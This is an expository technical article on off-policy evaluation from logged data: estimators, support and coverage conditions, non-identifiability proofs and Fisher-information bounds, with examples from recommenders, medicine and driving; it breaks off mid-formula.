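# Exploration coverage and the limits of policy evaluation from logged data

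## What does it mean to evaluate a policy from logged data?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records of what happened under other rules. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *logging policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the records. The *target policy* is the new policy to be evaluated, and its *value* is the total reward (or cost) to expect from running it.

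Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with decisions made for long-term reward, have worked on this problem, as have statisticians who study medical treatments. The two groups often do not know each other's results, as Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) remark in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*. The terms therefore vary, and many papers write "behaviour policy" for the logging policy, "evaluation policy" for the target policy and "propensity" for the probability of an action.

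The obvious way to learn a policy's value is to run the policy and average the rewards. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues call this the gold standard in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, but add that it can be very expensive in industry and is often impossible in academic work. In medicine, trying a poor treatment rule harms patients, while hospitals already hold records of many thousands of treatment decisions. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) explain in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that a streaming service screens candidate recommendation systems on its logs before any live test, partly because a bad candidate would give users worse recommendations. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes evaluating self-driving cars on real roads as typically expensive and potentially hazardous.

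### A single decision

The simplest setting is the *contextual bandit*. A context $x$ arrives, such as a patient's condition or a user and the time of day. The policy picks an action $a$, and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 follows. Then a fresh context arrives, and the earlier action has no influence on it. Write $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the target policy takes action $a$ in context $x$, $\mu(a\mid x)$ for the same probability under the logging policy, and $\bar r(x,a)$ for the average reward of that action in that context. The value of the target policy is then

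$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big].$$

If the "reward" is 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise, the value is simply a failure rate.

The log consists of $n$ records $(x_i,a_i,r_i)$, ideally each with the probability $\mu(a_i\mid x_i)$. Each record includes the reward for the chosen action only. In an example from *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), a website records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Averaging the logged rewards therefore estimates the value of the logging policy, not the policy being evaluated.

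A small example makes the difficulty concrete. There is one context and there are three actions.

| Action | Logging policy | Target policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | unknown, between 0 and 1 |

A log of 1,000 records will contain about 900 uses of A, about 100 of B and none of C, although the target policy would choose C half the time. Calculations with this example use a reward variance of 0.25 for every action, the largest possible for a reward between 0 and 1. For A and B, this means the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For C, 0.25 is only an upper bound, because a variance of exactly 0.25 would require an average reward of 0.5, and there is no evidence for that.

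### Decisions in sequence

Many decisions change the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, which Li, Bi and Ding (2026) set out in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*. At each step the system is in a state $s$, which serves as the context. The policy chooses an action $a$, a reward follows, and the next state comes from a probability distribution $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The Markov assumption is that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The value $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. Other work sums rewards over a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon.

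How often a policy reaches each pair of state and action is its *visitation distribution*:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy finds itself in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the numbers add up to one. With this definition the value of a long and complicated process collapses into a single weighted average,

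$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bar r(s,a).$$

Two policies in the same environment thus differ in value only because of where they go and how often, so comparing their choices state by state can mislead. A driving policy that follows the car ahead slightly more closely may make the same choices as the logged drivers at nearly every moment, yet end up far more often in emergencies that those drivers seldom met.

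### Three estimators

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects the proportions in the log. It multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

In the example, a record of B has weight $0.3/0.1=3$ and a record of A has weight $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$. Each record of B counts three times because the target policy would choose B three times as often. The estimate is right on average because the expected weighted reward in a given context is $\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)$, where the two $\mu$'s cancel, leaving the target policy's average reward in that context.

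This estimator needs the logging probabilities, or good estimates of them, but no model of the rewards. Its estimates can be noisy. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a target policy that spreads its choices evenly over the ten best. A logging policy that picked evenly among the ten items with the highest (noisy) predicted rewards gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 records as uniform random logging gave from 100,000. Uniform logging needed more records because only one in a thousand falls on an item that the target policy would choose, and that record has a weight of 1,000. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This *weighted* or *self-normalised* version is less noisy but has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

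The *direct method* starts from the other end. It fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of any action in any context, and averages the predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

This method doesn't use logging probabilities or divide by small numbers, so its estimates usually vary much less. But it needs a reward model that is accurate where the target policy acts. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts typically fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly in regions that hardly matter for the evaluation. More data may not fix this. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) note in their lecture *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that if the true rewards are nonlinear and the fitted model is linear, the error remains however much data is logged.

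The *doubly robust* estimator uses the reward model as a baseline and the weights to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the logging probabilities are correct but the reward model is wrong, the second term is an inverse propensity estimate of the model's error, and adding it removes that error on average. If the reward model is correct but the probabilities are wrong, the differences $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ average to zero, so errors in the weights introduce no bias. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be correct. Even when the probabilities are known exactly, a decent reward model helps, because the weights multiply small residuals instead of whole rewards.

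The model should be fitted on different records from those used in the average, so analysts usually split the log. Uehara and colleagues report that, with such a split, the estimator still reaches the lowest mean squared error attainable in large samples even if the errors of both fitted components shrink only somewhat faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is slower than the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

All three methods extend to sequences. The direct method fits a model of rewards and transitions and computes the target policy's value inside it. Weighting can apply to whole histories by multiplying the ratios from every step, but the weights can grow quickly. A ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 1,024. Weighting can instead apply to visits, using the single weight $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\mu}(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, but this requires estimating those visitation distributions.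 In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) built the sequential doubly robust estimator by treating each step as a separate bandit problem, whose "reward" is the immediate reward plus the estimate for the remaining steps.

### What the log must contain

The cancellation in inverse propensity weighting works only for actions that the logging policy sometimes takes. This is the *support condition*:

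$$\pi(a\mid x)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \mu(a\mid x)>0\quad\text{for every context } x \text{ and action } a.$$

For sequences, the corresponding requirement is that $d^{\mu}(s,a)>0$ wherever $d^{\pi}(s,a)>0$. The three-action example violates the condition at C, so the log alone cannot determine the target policy's value. The direct method still gives an estimate for C, but that estimate comes from the fitted model's assumptions, because the log contains no observations of C.

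The condition either holds or fails, and it can hold even when the log has little or no data on an action. An action with a logging probability of 0.0001 satisfies it, yet a log of 1,000 records has about a 90% chance of not containing that action. *Coverage* is the degree to which the log contains what the target policy would visit. Fisher information is one way to measure how much precision an estimate loses when coverage is low.

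Every formula above also assumes *consistency* and *unconfoundedness*. Consistency means that the reward in a record depends on the action in that record, and not on actions taken elsewhere. A home page with one recommendation slot fits this assumption well enough, but a feed with several slots or a social network may not, as Douglas and colleagues acknowledge. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same recorded context, the choice of action is independent of how well each action would have turned out. This holds by construction when software draws the action at random from probabilities that depend only on that context. It can fail in medical data, because doctors do not choose treatments at random and they see things that are never recorded.

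A published log can lose this property even when the original had it. Yahoo's Today Module, a content recommender, reduced 1,193 user features to six dimensions, and the public data contain only those six. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) opens with this case and proves that a release guarantees recovery of a policy's value exactly when all the situations it merges into one record have the same importance weight for each action. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and the target policy gives it to everybody. Treated patients then have a weight of 1.25 if their case is severe and 5 if it is mild. If the release omits severity, the policy's value generally can't be recovered, however many patients are added.

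### An estimate, an interval and a certificate

Someone who asks for an evaluation may want any of three things, and a method that provides one may not provide the others.

A good *estimate* is a number that tends to lie close to the true value. The usual yardstick is mean squared error, which adds the variance of the estimate to the square of its bias. An *interval* is a range computed from the data, and it is valid at level $1-\delta$ if the procedure captures the true value with at least that probability. When no importance weight exceeds $w_{\max}$ and the support condition holds, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a valid interval around the inverse propensity estimate:

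$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}\ \pm\ w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The catalogue of 10,000 items shows how much wider a guaranteed interval can be than the typical error. Suppose uniform logging produces 100,000 records and the ten best items earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The estimate will typically miss by about 0.07, which is tolerable for many purposes. Hoeffding's 95% interval, with a largest weight of 1,000, is the estimate plus or minus 4.3, which is too wide to be useful for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality, which Agarwal and Kakade use to sharpen the result, accounts for the variance and narrows the interval to roughly plus or minus 0.22 if the variance is known.

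Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and that people use approximations based on the normal curve instead. These can fail badly. With 1,000 uniform records instead of 100,000, there is a 37% chance that the log contains none of the target policy's ten items. Every term in the average is then 0, so the estimate is wrongly 0 and the approximate interval has zero width.

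A *certificate* is a statement whose chance of being wrong is bounded in advance, such as "the failure rate is at most 1%". In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh present an algorithm that lets the user choose a performance floor and an error probability $\delta$, and returns a policy below the floor with probability at most $\delta$. The bound applies to the whole procedure, including the choice of which policy to return. Computing a valid interval for each policy separately doesn't guarantee this. If a team tests twenty policies that all lie below the floor, each on independent data with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass with probability 64%. A procedure that never approves any policy also meets the requirement, so a certificate is useful only if the data are good enough for acceptable policies to pass.

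Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a policy learned from hospital records should not be used until someone can certify, with quantified confidence, that it improves on current practice. Such a certificate also concerns future performance. Logged data can be used to estimate what would have happened if the target policy had been running when the data were collected, but that estimate applies to the future only if contexts and rewards keep the same distribution.

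A recent medical study comes close to that situation but falls short of it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to learn a rule for when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. The study evaluated the rule with the weighted form of importance weighting, on data that included 10,217 patients from 227 US hospitals outside the group that supplied the training data. The estimated gain over the clinicians' decisions was 31 (95% interval 15 to 52) on the study's own reward scale, which combines survival with several clinical measurements. The interval accounts for chance in which patients entered the data but not for anything the doctors saw that the records lack, so it is not a certificate. The study's additional checks can make such hidden influences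 less plausible but cannot bound them. The rule also differs greatly from the recorded practice, since it would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, where clinicians started it in 31%.

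## Why can no method tell what happens where the log never went?

In the three-action example, the target policy chooses C half the time, but the log contains no record of C. Neither a better estimator nor a much larger log can fill this gap, as a short proof shows.

### Two environments with the same log

Take two environments, $M_0$ and $M_1$. Contexts arrive with the same probabilities in both. Every action that the logging policy sometimes takes in a context also has the same distribution of rewards in both. The environments differ only in the rewards of actions that the logging policy never takes. In environment $M_j$, the probability of a particular log of $n$ records is

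$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\,\mu(a_i\mid x_i)\,q_j(r_i\mid x_i,a_i),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of contexts and $q_j$ the distribution of rewards. A log that includes an action with $\mu(a_i\mid x_i)=0$ has probability zero in both environments. For any other log, all the factors are equal, because $q_0$ and $q_1$ agree on every action that can appear. So every possible log is exactly as likely in $M_0$ as in $M_1$.

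An estimator computes a number from a log, and may also use the logging probabilities, the target policy and some random draws. Since the logs have the same distribution in both environments, the estimates do too. This holds for any estimator, from a simple average to a large neural network, and for every $n$.

The target policy's values $V_0$ and $V_1$ can still differ, because the policy takes some of the unlogged actions. If they differ by $\Delta$, any estimate is at least $\Delta/2$ away from one of them. The estimator's error is therefore $\Delta/2$ or more at least half the time in at least one of the two environments.

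The same limit applies to intervals and certificates. A valid 95% interval must contain $V_0$ in 95% of logs and $V_1$ in 95% of logs, so in at least 90% of logs it contains both and is at least $\Delta$ wide. A certificate that the failure rate is at most 1% may be true in $M_0$ and false in $M_1$. A procedure that issues it with probability at most $\delta$ in $M_1$ then also issues it with probability at most $\delta$ in $M_0$, where it would be correct.

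This problem appears in many fields under different names. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers in causal inference call it "positivity violations" and bandit researchers call it "deficient support", while ecologists find animals using habitats that the study's definition of available habitat left out. The construction also reappears in a newer setting in *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), a paper on AI models that change while in use. The paper fixes the outcomes at every evaluated condition and builds two bounded response surfaces that differ at a single unevaluated point.

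### The interval of possible values

In the example, A and B together contribute $0.2\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.5 = 0.25$ to the target policy's value. C contributes $0.5c$, where $c$ is its unknown average reward. Since $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the value can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and each number in that range is the true value in some environment that produces the same logs.

With 1,000 records, averaging the rewards of A and B separately gives their joint contribution with a typical error of about 0.015. With 100,000 records, that error falls to about 0.0015. The two ends of the interval become more precise, but they stay 0.5 apart.

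The safest single guess is the midpoint, 0.5, which can be wrong by 0.25. A bound from Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, shows that no estimator does better in the worst case. For any set $B$ of actions and rewards with averages between 0 and $R$, the worst-case mean squared error of every estimator is at least

$$\tfrac14\,R^2\,\pi(B)^2\,\Pr(\text{no record has an action in } B).$$

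When $B$ contains only action C, the last factor is 1 at every sample size. The bound is then $\tfrac14\times0.5^2=0.0625$, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.25.

For the general case, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value into a part from logged actions, which the log determines, and a part from unlogged ones, which it does not. If all rewards lie between $\ell$ and $u$, the second part lies between $\ell D$ and $uD$, where

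$$D=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\Big]$$

is the probability that the target policy chooses an unlogged action. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call $D$ the *support divergence*. The interval is $(u-\ell)D$ wide, and without further assumptions nobody can shrink it. A small $D$ may be tolerable. With rewards between 0 and 1 and unlogged actions in 2% of cases, the interval is only 0.02 wide, which is often enough to choose between two recommendation systems but not to certify a failure rate below 1%.

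Two policies can be compared even when neither value is known. Suppose a rival policy also picks C half the time and picks B otherwise. Its value is $0.25+0.5c$, the same as the target policy's, whatever $c$ is. Li (2026) proves in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* that, in general, the width for the difference between two policies' values depends only on how far their probabilities for unlogged actions differ.

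Li tested this on AI tool selection by comparing a learned policy with a simple text-matching baseline in five runs where the log omitted some tools. The policies' absolute values were unknown in all five. Li then made the learned policy follow the baseline wherever the two disagreed and at least one of their choices was unlogged, which made the difference between their values identifiable in all five runs. Declining to act whenever a tool was unlogged worked worse than leaving the policy unchanged (an average width of 0.21 against 0.13, on a reward scale from −1 to 1), because it also removed cases where both policies would have chosen the same unlogged tool. Sampling error remained, and it was large enough that Li could not certify an improvement in any of the study's 15 runs on public data.

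### What the proof assumes

The first of the proof's two premises is that both environments are possible, meaning that no accepted assumption ties the rewards of unlogged actions to those of logged ones. If we assume instead that C's average reward lies within 0.1 of B's, this excludes the environments with $c$ below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the interval shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. Knowledge from outside the log, such as a clinical trial of the same drug, also helps by excluding environments.

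The other premise is that nobody collects new data by trying C. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning systems, similarly concludes that more samples from the same policy do not help, and that one must either make a structural assumption or intervene to give the missing action a positive probability.

A model fitted to A and B may well predict C's reward correctly, but the proof shows that no one can tell from the log whether the prediction is correct.

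### When decisions come in sequence

In a sequence, one unlogged action can lead to states that the log does not contain, so everything that follows may be unknown. Call the first time the target policy takes a state-action pair outside the log's support its *exit*. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ have the same starting states and agree on rewards and transitions at every logged pair, and imagine running the target policy in both with the same random draws. The two runs are identical until the exit, and a run that never exits earns the same return in both. The values therefore differ only through runs that exit, and each of those can differ by at most the range $G$ of the return:

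$$|J_0-J_1|\ \le\ \rho\,G,\qquad \rho=\Pr(\text{the target policy ever exits}).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $G$ is the horizon $H$, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ with discounting. The interval can be narrower than $\rho G$, because the log determines the rewards before the exit and an unlogged action may lead back to states the log covers. In a discounted process that never ends, even a tiny chance of exit at each step can make $\rho$ equal to 1. A sharper bound then replaces $\rho$ with the average of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the exit occurs. Runs without an exit count as zero, and late exits add little to the bound.

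The log can reveal $\rho$ itself. The target policy begins in the same states as the logging policy. If the logging policy sometimes takes action $a$ in state $s$, it also sometimes reaches every state that can follow. So for as long as the target policy has taken only logged pairs, it is in a state that the logging policy visits too. The exit must therefore be an unlogged action in a logged state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy* (2022) contains this induction, carried out separately for each time step, as a fixed horizon requires. Writing $e(s)$ for the probability of an eventual exit from state $s$,

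$$e(s)=\sum_{a\ \text{unlogged}}\pi(a\mid s)\;+\sum_{a\ \text{logged}}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e(s').$$

The analyst knows $\pi$ and can estimate $P$ from the log at every logged pair. Starting from $e=0$ everywhere and applying the equation $k$ times gives the probability of an exit within $k$ steps. Averaging over the starting states then gives $\rho$.

The probability that a policy exits the log grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose that in every logged state a driving policy has a 1% chance of doing something no logged driver did there, and let the return be 1 if the car ever crashes and 0 otherwise. Over 10 steps the exit probability is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 0.10, so the crash probabilities consistent with the log span a range of at most 0.10. The bound rises to 0.63 over 100 steps and 0.99 over 500.

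The log does not show where the policy goes after an exit or whether it returns. Some algorithms alter the model to handle this. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) sends every unlogged pair to an added state where the process stays forever and earns nothing. When rewards cannot be negative, the value in this altered model is a lower bound on the true value, and giving the added state the largest possible reward yields an upper bound. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) gives a related inequality for a learner that knows only part of its environment. A policy's true value is at least its value in a model built from the known part, minus the probability of reaching an unknown state.

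How much the log must cover depends on the question. Evaluating one policy requires data on the state-action pairs that the policy visits. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, note that evaluating all policies at once requires every pair that any policy could reach, whereas learning a best policy requires only the pairs that one optimal policy visits. If the log lacks even those, some loss remains no matter how much data it contains. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) attributes this loss to the rewards in places that the optimal policy reaches and the logging policy does not. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves a lower bound for learning by using two models that differ only in the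 final rewards of two actions absent from the data.

### Which way inverse propensity weighting errs

Inverse propensity weighting still returns a number when support is missing. Its average over many logs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{IPW}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\mu(a\mid x)\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]=V(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big].$$

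The estimator in effect gives every unlogged action a reward of zero. Its bias is therefore the negative of the reward that the target policy would earn from those actions, as Sachdeva and colleagues also derive.

If rewards cannot be negative, zero is the worst case, so the estimate errs on the low side. In the three-action example, it averages 0.25, the bottom of the interval. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) observe in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that such an estimate may drastically understate a policy's value but will not overstate it on average when the logging probabilities are accurate.

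The same arithmetic is dangerous when the recorded outcome is a harm. Suppose the log records 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, A and B fail 1% of the time, and C always fails. The target policy's true failure rate is 50.5%, but the estimate averages 0.5%. A policy that always chose C would get an estimate of exactly zero failures. An analyst who picks the policy with the lowest estimated harm will therefore tend to favor untested actions.

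Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time and each gives a reward of −1, the estimator omits −0.6 of its value. Both policies then have an estimated value of −0.1, so an algorithm that maximises the estimate may return the bad one even with infinite data.

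Recoding the outcome reverses the direction of the error. If the analyst records 1 for *no* failure, the estimated success rate in the failure example averages 49.5%. This implies a failure rate of 50.5%, the top of the interval, whatever C's true failure rate. Anyone who uses this estimator to measure harm should therefore score outcomes so that zero is the worst, or add the largest possible harm for each unlogged choice.

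The other estimators can err in either direction. The self-normalised version approaches the average outcome over the logged actions alone, here a failure rate of 1%. This is too low if the unlogged actions fail more often than the logged ones and too high if they fail less often. The doubly robust estimator relies only on the reward model for C, as the direct method does, because its correction needs records of C.

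The average weight does at least indicate missing support. It is 1 with full support and $1-D$ with missing support, which is 0.5 in the example. For sequences, weighting whole histories leaves out the entire return of every run that exits the support. These runs matter most if accidents happen mostly after unusual actions.

### Several logging policies

Most organisations have logs from more than one policy because they update their systems. Pooling these logs combines their support, so an action counts as logged in a context if any of the policies sometimes took it there. Suppose an earlier deployment always chose C, and its 1,000 records are added to the 1,000 from the logging policy in the example. The pooled data cover all three actions, so the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 shrinks to a single point, apart from sampling error.

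The weights must reflect the pooling. With $n_k$ records from logging policy $\mu_k$, the right denominator is the average policy

$$\bar\mu(a\mid x)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\mu_k(a\mid x).$$

Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, prove that weights based on $\bar\mu$ give an unbiased estimate if the average policy covers the target policy. Weights based on each record's own logging policy instead require every logging policy to cover the target policy. In the example with 2,000 records, this second method gives half the correct value on average, because each half of the data supplies only its own part of the sum and the estimator then divides by all 2,000. Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, show that knowing which policy produced each record does not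 lower the smallest attainable variance.

When decisions are made in sequence, pooling logs from different policies can cover a path that none of them followed. If one policy drove up a road to a junction, and another reached the junction from elsewhere and turned left, the pooled log covers driving up that road and turning left. This relies on the Markov assumption, which here means that the outcome of the turn does not depend on how the car reached the junction.

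Pooling matters most when the logging policies are *deterministic*, always taking the same action in a given context. A single deterministic policy provides data on only one action per context, so the width of the interval is the range of rewards times the probability that the target policy chooses a different action. Strehl and colleagues note that a sequence of such policies can replace randomisation. A website that always shows advertisement $a$ on day 1 and $b$ on day 2, with equal numbers of visitors, has in effect shown each with probability 0.5. But this requires visitors and their responses to follow the same distribution on both days. If day 1 is a Friday and day 2 a Saturday, the comparison mixes the effects of the advertisement and the weekend.

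When the log comes from one fixed deterministic policy, estimating what a different action would have done for the same customer requires assumptions. The online marketplace Mercari used such a policy to decide which customers received a coupon. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2023), Narita, Okumura and colleagues compared customers just on either side of the policy's decision boundary and predicted that offering more coupons would raise revenue by more than their cost. To extend that result to customers far from the boundary, they assumed that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same for every customer.

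Old logs can't help evaluate an action that did not exist when they were made, such as recommending a newly added film. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) discusses this problem along with deterministic logging. Logs from systems that learn efficiently can also be poor for evaluating other policies, because these systems soon stop trying actions that look bad. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) found that logs from the more efficient exploration methods gave biased estimates for other policies, while logs from a method that kept choosing some actions uniformly at random gave good estimates.

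### Positive probability is not yet data

Even if an action satisfies the support condition, it is missing from all $n$ records with probability $(1-\mu(a))^n$. The two-environment argument then applies again to logs that lack the action, because environments that differ only in that action's reward produce each such log with equal probability.

More data helps when the logging probability is small but not zero. In the earlier example, an action has a logging probability of 0.0001, so about 90% of logs of 1,000 records lack it. If the target policy takes that action half the time, the lower bound of Li, Munos and Szepesvári gives a worst-case root-mean-square error of at least 0.24 for logs of that size, almost as bad as having no support. At 100,000 records, the chance that the action is missing is about 1 in 22,000, and the remaining problem is the large error from having few observations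 of it.

When there are many actions, some are bound to be missing from a short log. With a catalogue of 10,000 items and a log of 100 records, the 100 items that the logging policy chooses least often have a combined probability of at most 1%, however the policy spreads its choices. There is therefore a probability of at least 0.366 that the log contains none of them. If a target policy chooses only among those items, every estimator of its value has a worst-case root-mean-square error of at least 0.30 on rewards between 0 and 1.

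An analyst who does not know the logging probabilities also cannot tell whether a missing action was impossible or only rare. If an action does not appear in 1,000 records, its logging probability could be zero or as high as 0.3%, since an action with a probability of 0.3% would be absent from about one in twenty logs of that size. Another thousand records would very likely include the action if its probability is 0.3%, but no amount of further logging will include it if its probability is zero.

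## How does Fisher information measure what a log says about a new policy?

A plain average works well for an action with thousands of records, but we can't estimate an action's value from the data if it has none. Rarely logged actions fall between these cases. *Fisher information* measures how much a set of records can contribute to an estimate. Combined with the Cramér-Rao bound, it gives the smallest error that any unbiased estimator can have.

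### The score and the Cramér-Rao bound

Start with one action whose average reward $\theta$ is unknown, and write $p(r;\theta)$ for the probability (or density) of a reward $r$. The *score* is the derivative

$$s=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(r;\theta).$$

A positive score means the observed reward would be more probable if $\theta$ were slightly higher. The score averages zero at the true $\theta$, and the Fisher information is the score's variance there, $I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[s^2]$. If the information is small, a small change in $\theta$ barely changes the probability of any data, so nearby values of $\theta$ are hard to tell apart.

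For normally distributed rewards with mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $(r-\theta)/\sigma^2$ and the information is $1/\sigma^2$. The same formulas hold for rewards that are either 0 or 1, with $\sigma^2=\theta(1-\theta)$. Information adds across independent records, so $n$ records contain $n/\sigma^2$.

The Cramér-Rao bound states that the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least 1/I, where I is the Fisher information in the data. An estimator $T$ is unbiased if its average equals $\theta$ for every possible $\theta$. Differentiating that equation with respect to $\theta$ shows that the covariance between $T$ and the score of the data is 1. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, and the variance of the score is I, so the variance of $T$ times I is at least 1. For example, a hundred rewards with variance 0.25 carry information of 400,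 so no unbiased estimate of their mean has a standard error below 0.05, a limit that the ordinary average reaches.

With several unknown parameters, each parameter has its own score. The Fisher information is then a matrix, and each entry is the average product of two scores.

### One decision, several actions

Now suppose there are no contexts and the logging policy chooses among several actions with probabilities $\mu(a)$. The unknown parameters are the average rewards $\theta_a$. A record $(a,r)$ has density $\mu(a)\,p(r;\theta_a)$. Since $\mu(a)$ does not depend on the parameters, it does not appear in the score, which is $(r-\theta_a)/\sigma^2(a)$ with respect to $\theta_a$ and 0 with respect to the other parameters.

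The average squared score for action $a$ is therefore $\mu(a)\times\sigma^2(a)/\sigma^4(a)=\mu(a)/\sigma^2(a)$. Each record contains only one action, so the product of the scores for two different actions is always 0. For $n$ records, the information matrix is

$$I=\operatorname{diag}\!\Big(\frac{n\,\mu(a)}{\sigma^2(a)}\Big).$$

The target policy's value is $V=\sum_a\pi(a)\theta_a$, and the bound for an unbiased estimate of it is

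$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)\ \ge\ \sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\,\sigma^2(a)}{n\,\mu(a)}.$$

Li and colleagues derive this result and write $V_1$ for the sum without the $n$. The log contains about $n\mu(a)$ uses of action $a$, so the average reward from those uses has a variance of about $\sigma^2(a)/(n\mu(a))$. The value weights that average by $\pi(a)$, so action $a$ contributes about $\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)/(n\mu(a))$ to the variance.

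Change the logging policy in the three-action example to 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so that it sometimes takes C, and let the log contain 10,000 records. The target policy still chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and every action has a reward variance of 0.25. Then

$$V_1=\frac{0.04\times0.25}{0.89}+\frac{0.09\times0.25}{0.10}+\frac{0.25\times0.25}{0.01}\approx0.01+0.23+6.25=6.49.$$

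Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of at least about 0.025. Running the target policy 10,000 times would give 0.005. The whole log therefore gives about as much precision as 385 runs of the target policy. Action C accounts for 96% of the variance, so more records of action A would barely reduce the standard error.

The limit rises quickly as C becomes rarer:

| Logging probability of C | Expected records of C | Smallest standard error of an unbiased estimate |
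|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.079 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite |

Contexts add one more source of error. Kallus and colleagues prove that the limit is then

$$\frac1n\left\{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\mu}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\Big)^2\sigma^2(x,a)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_x\big[v(x)\big]\right\},$$

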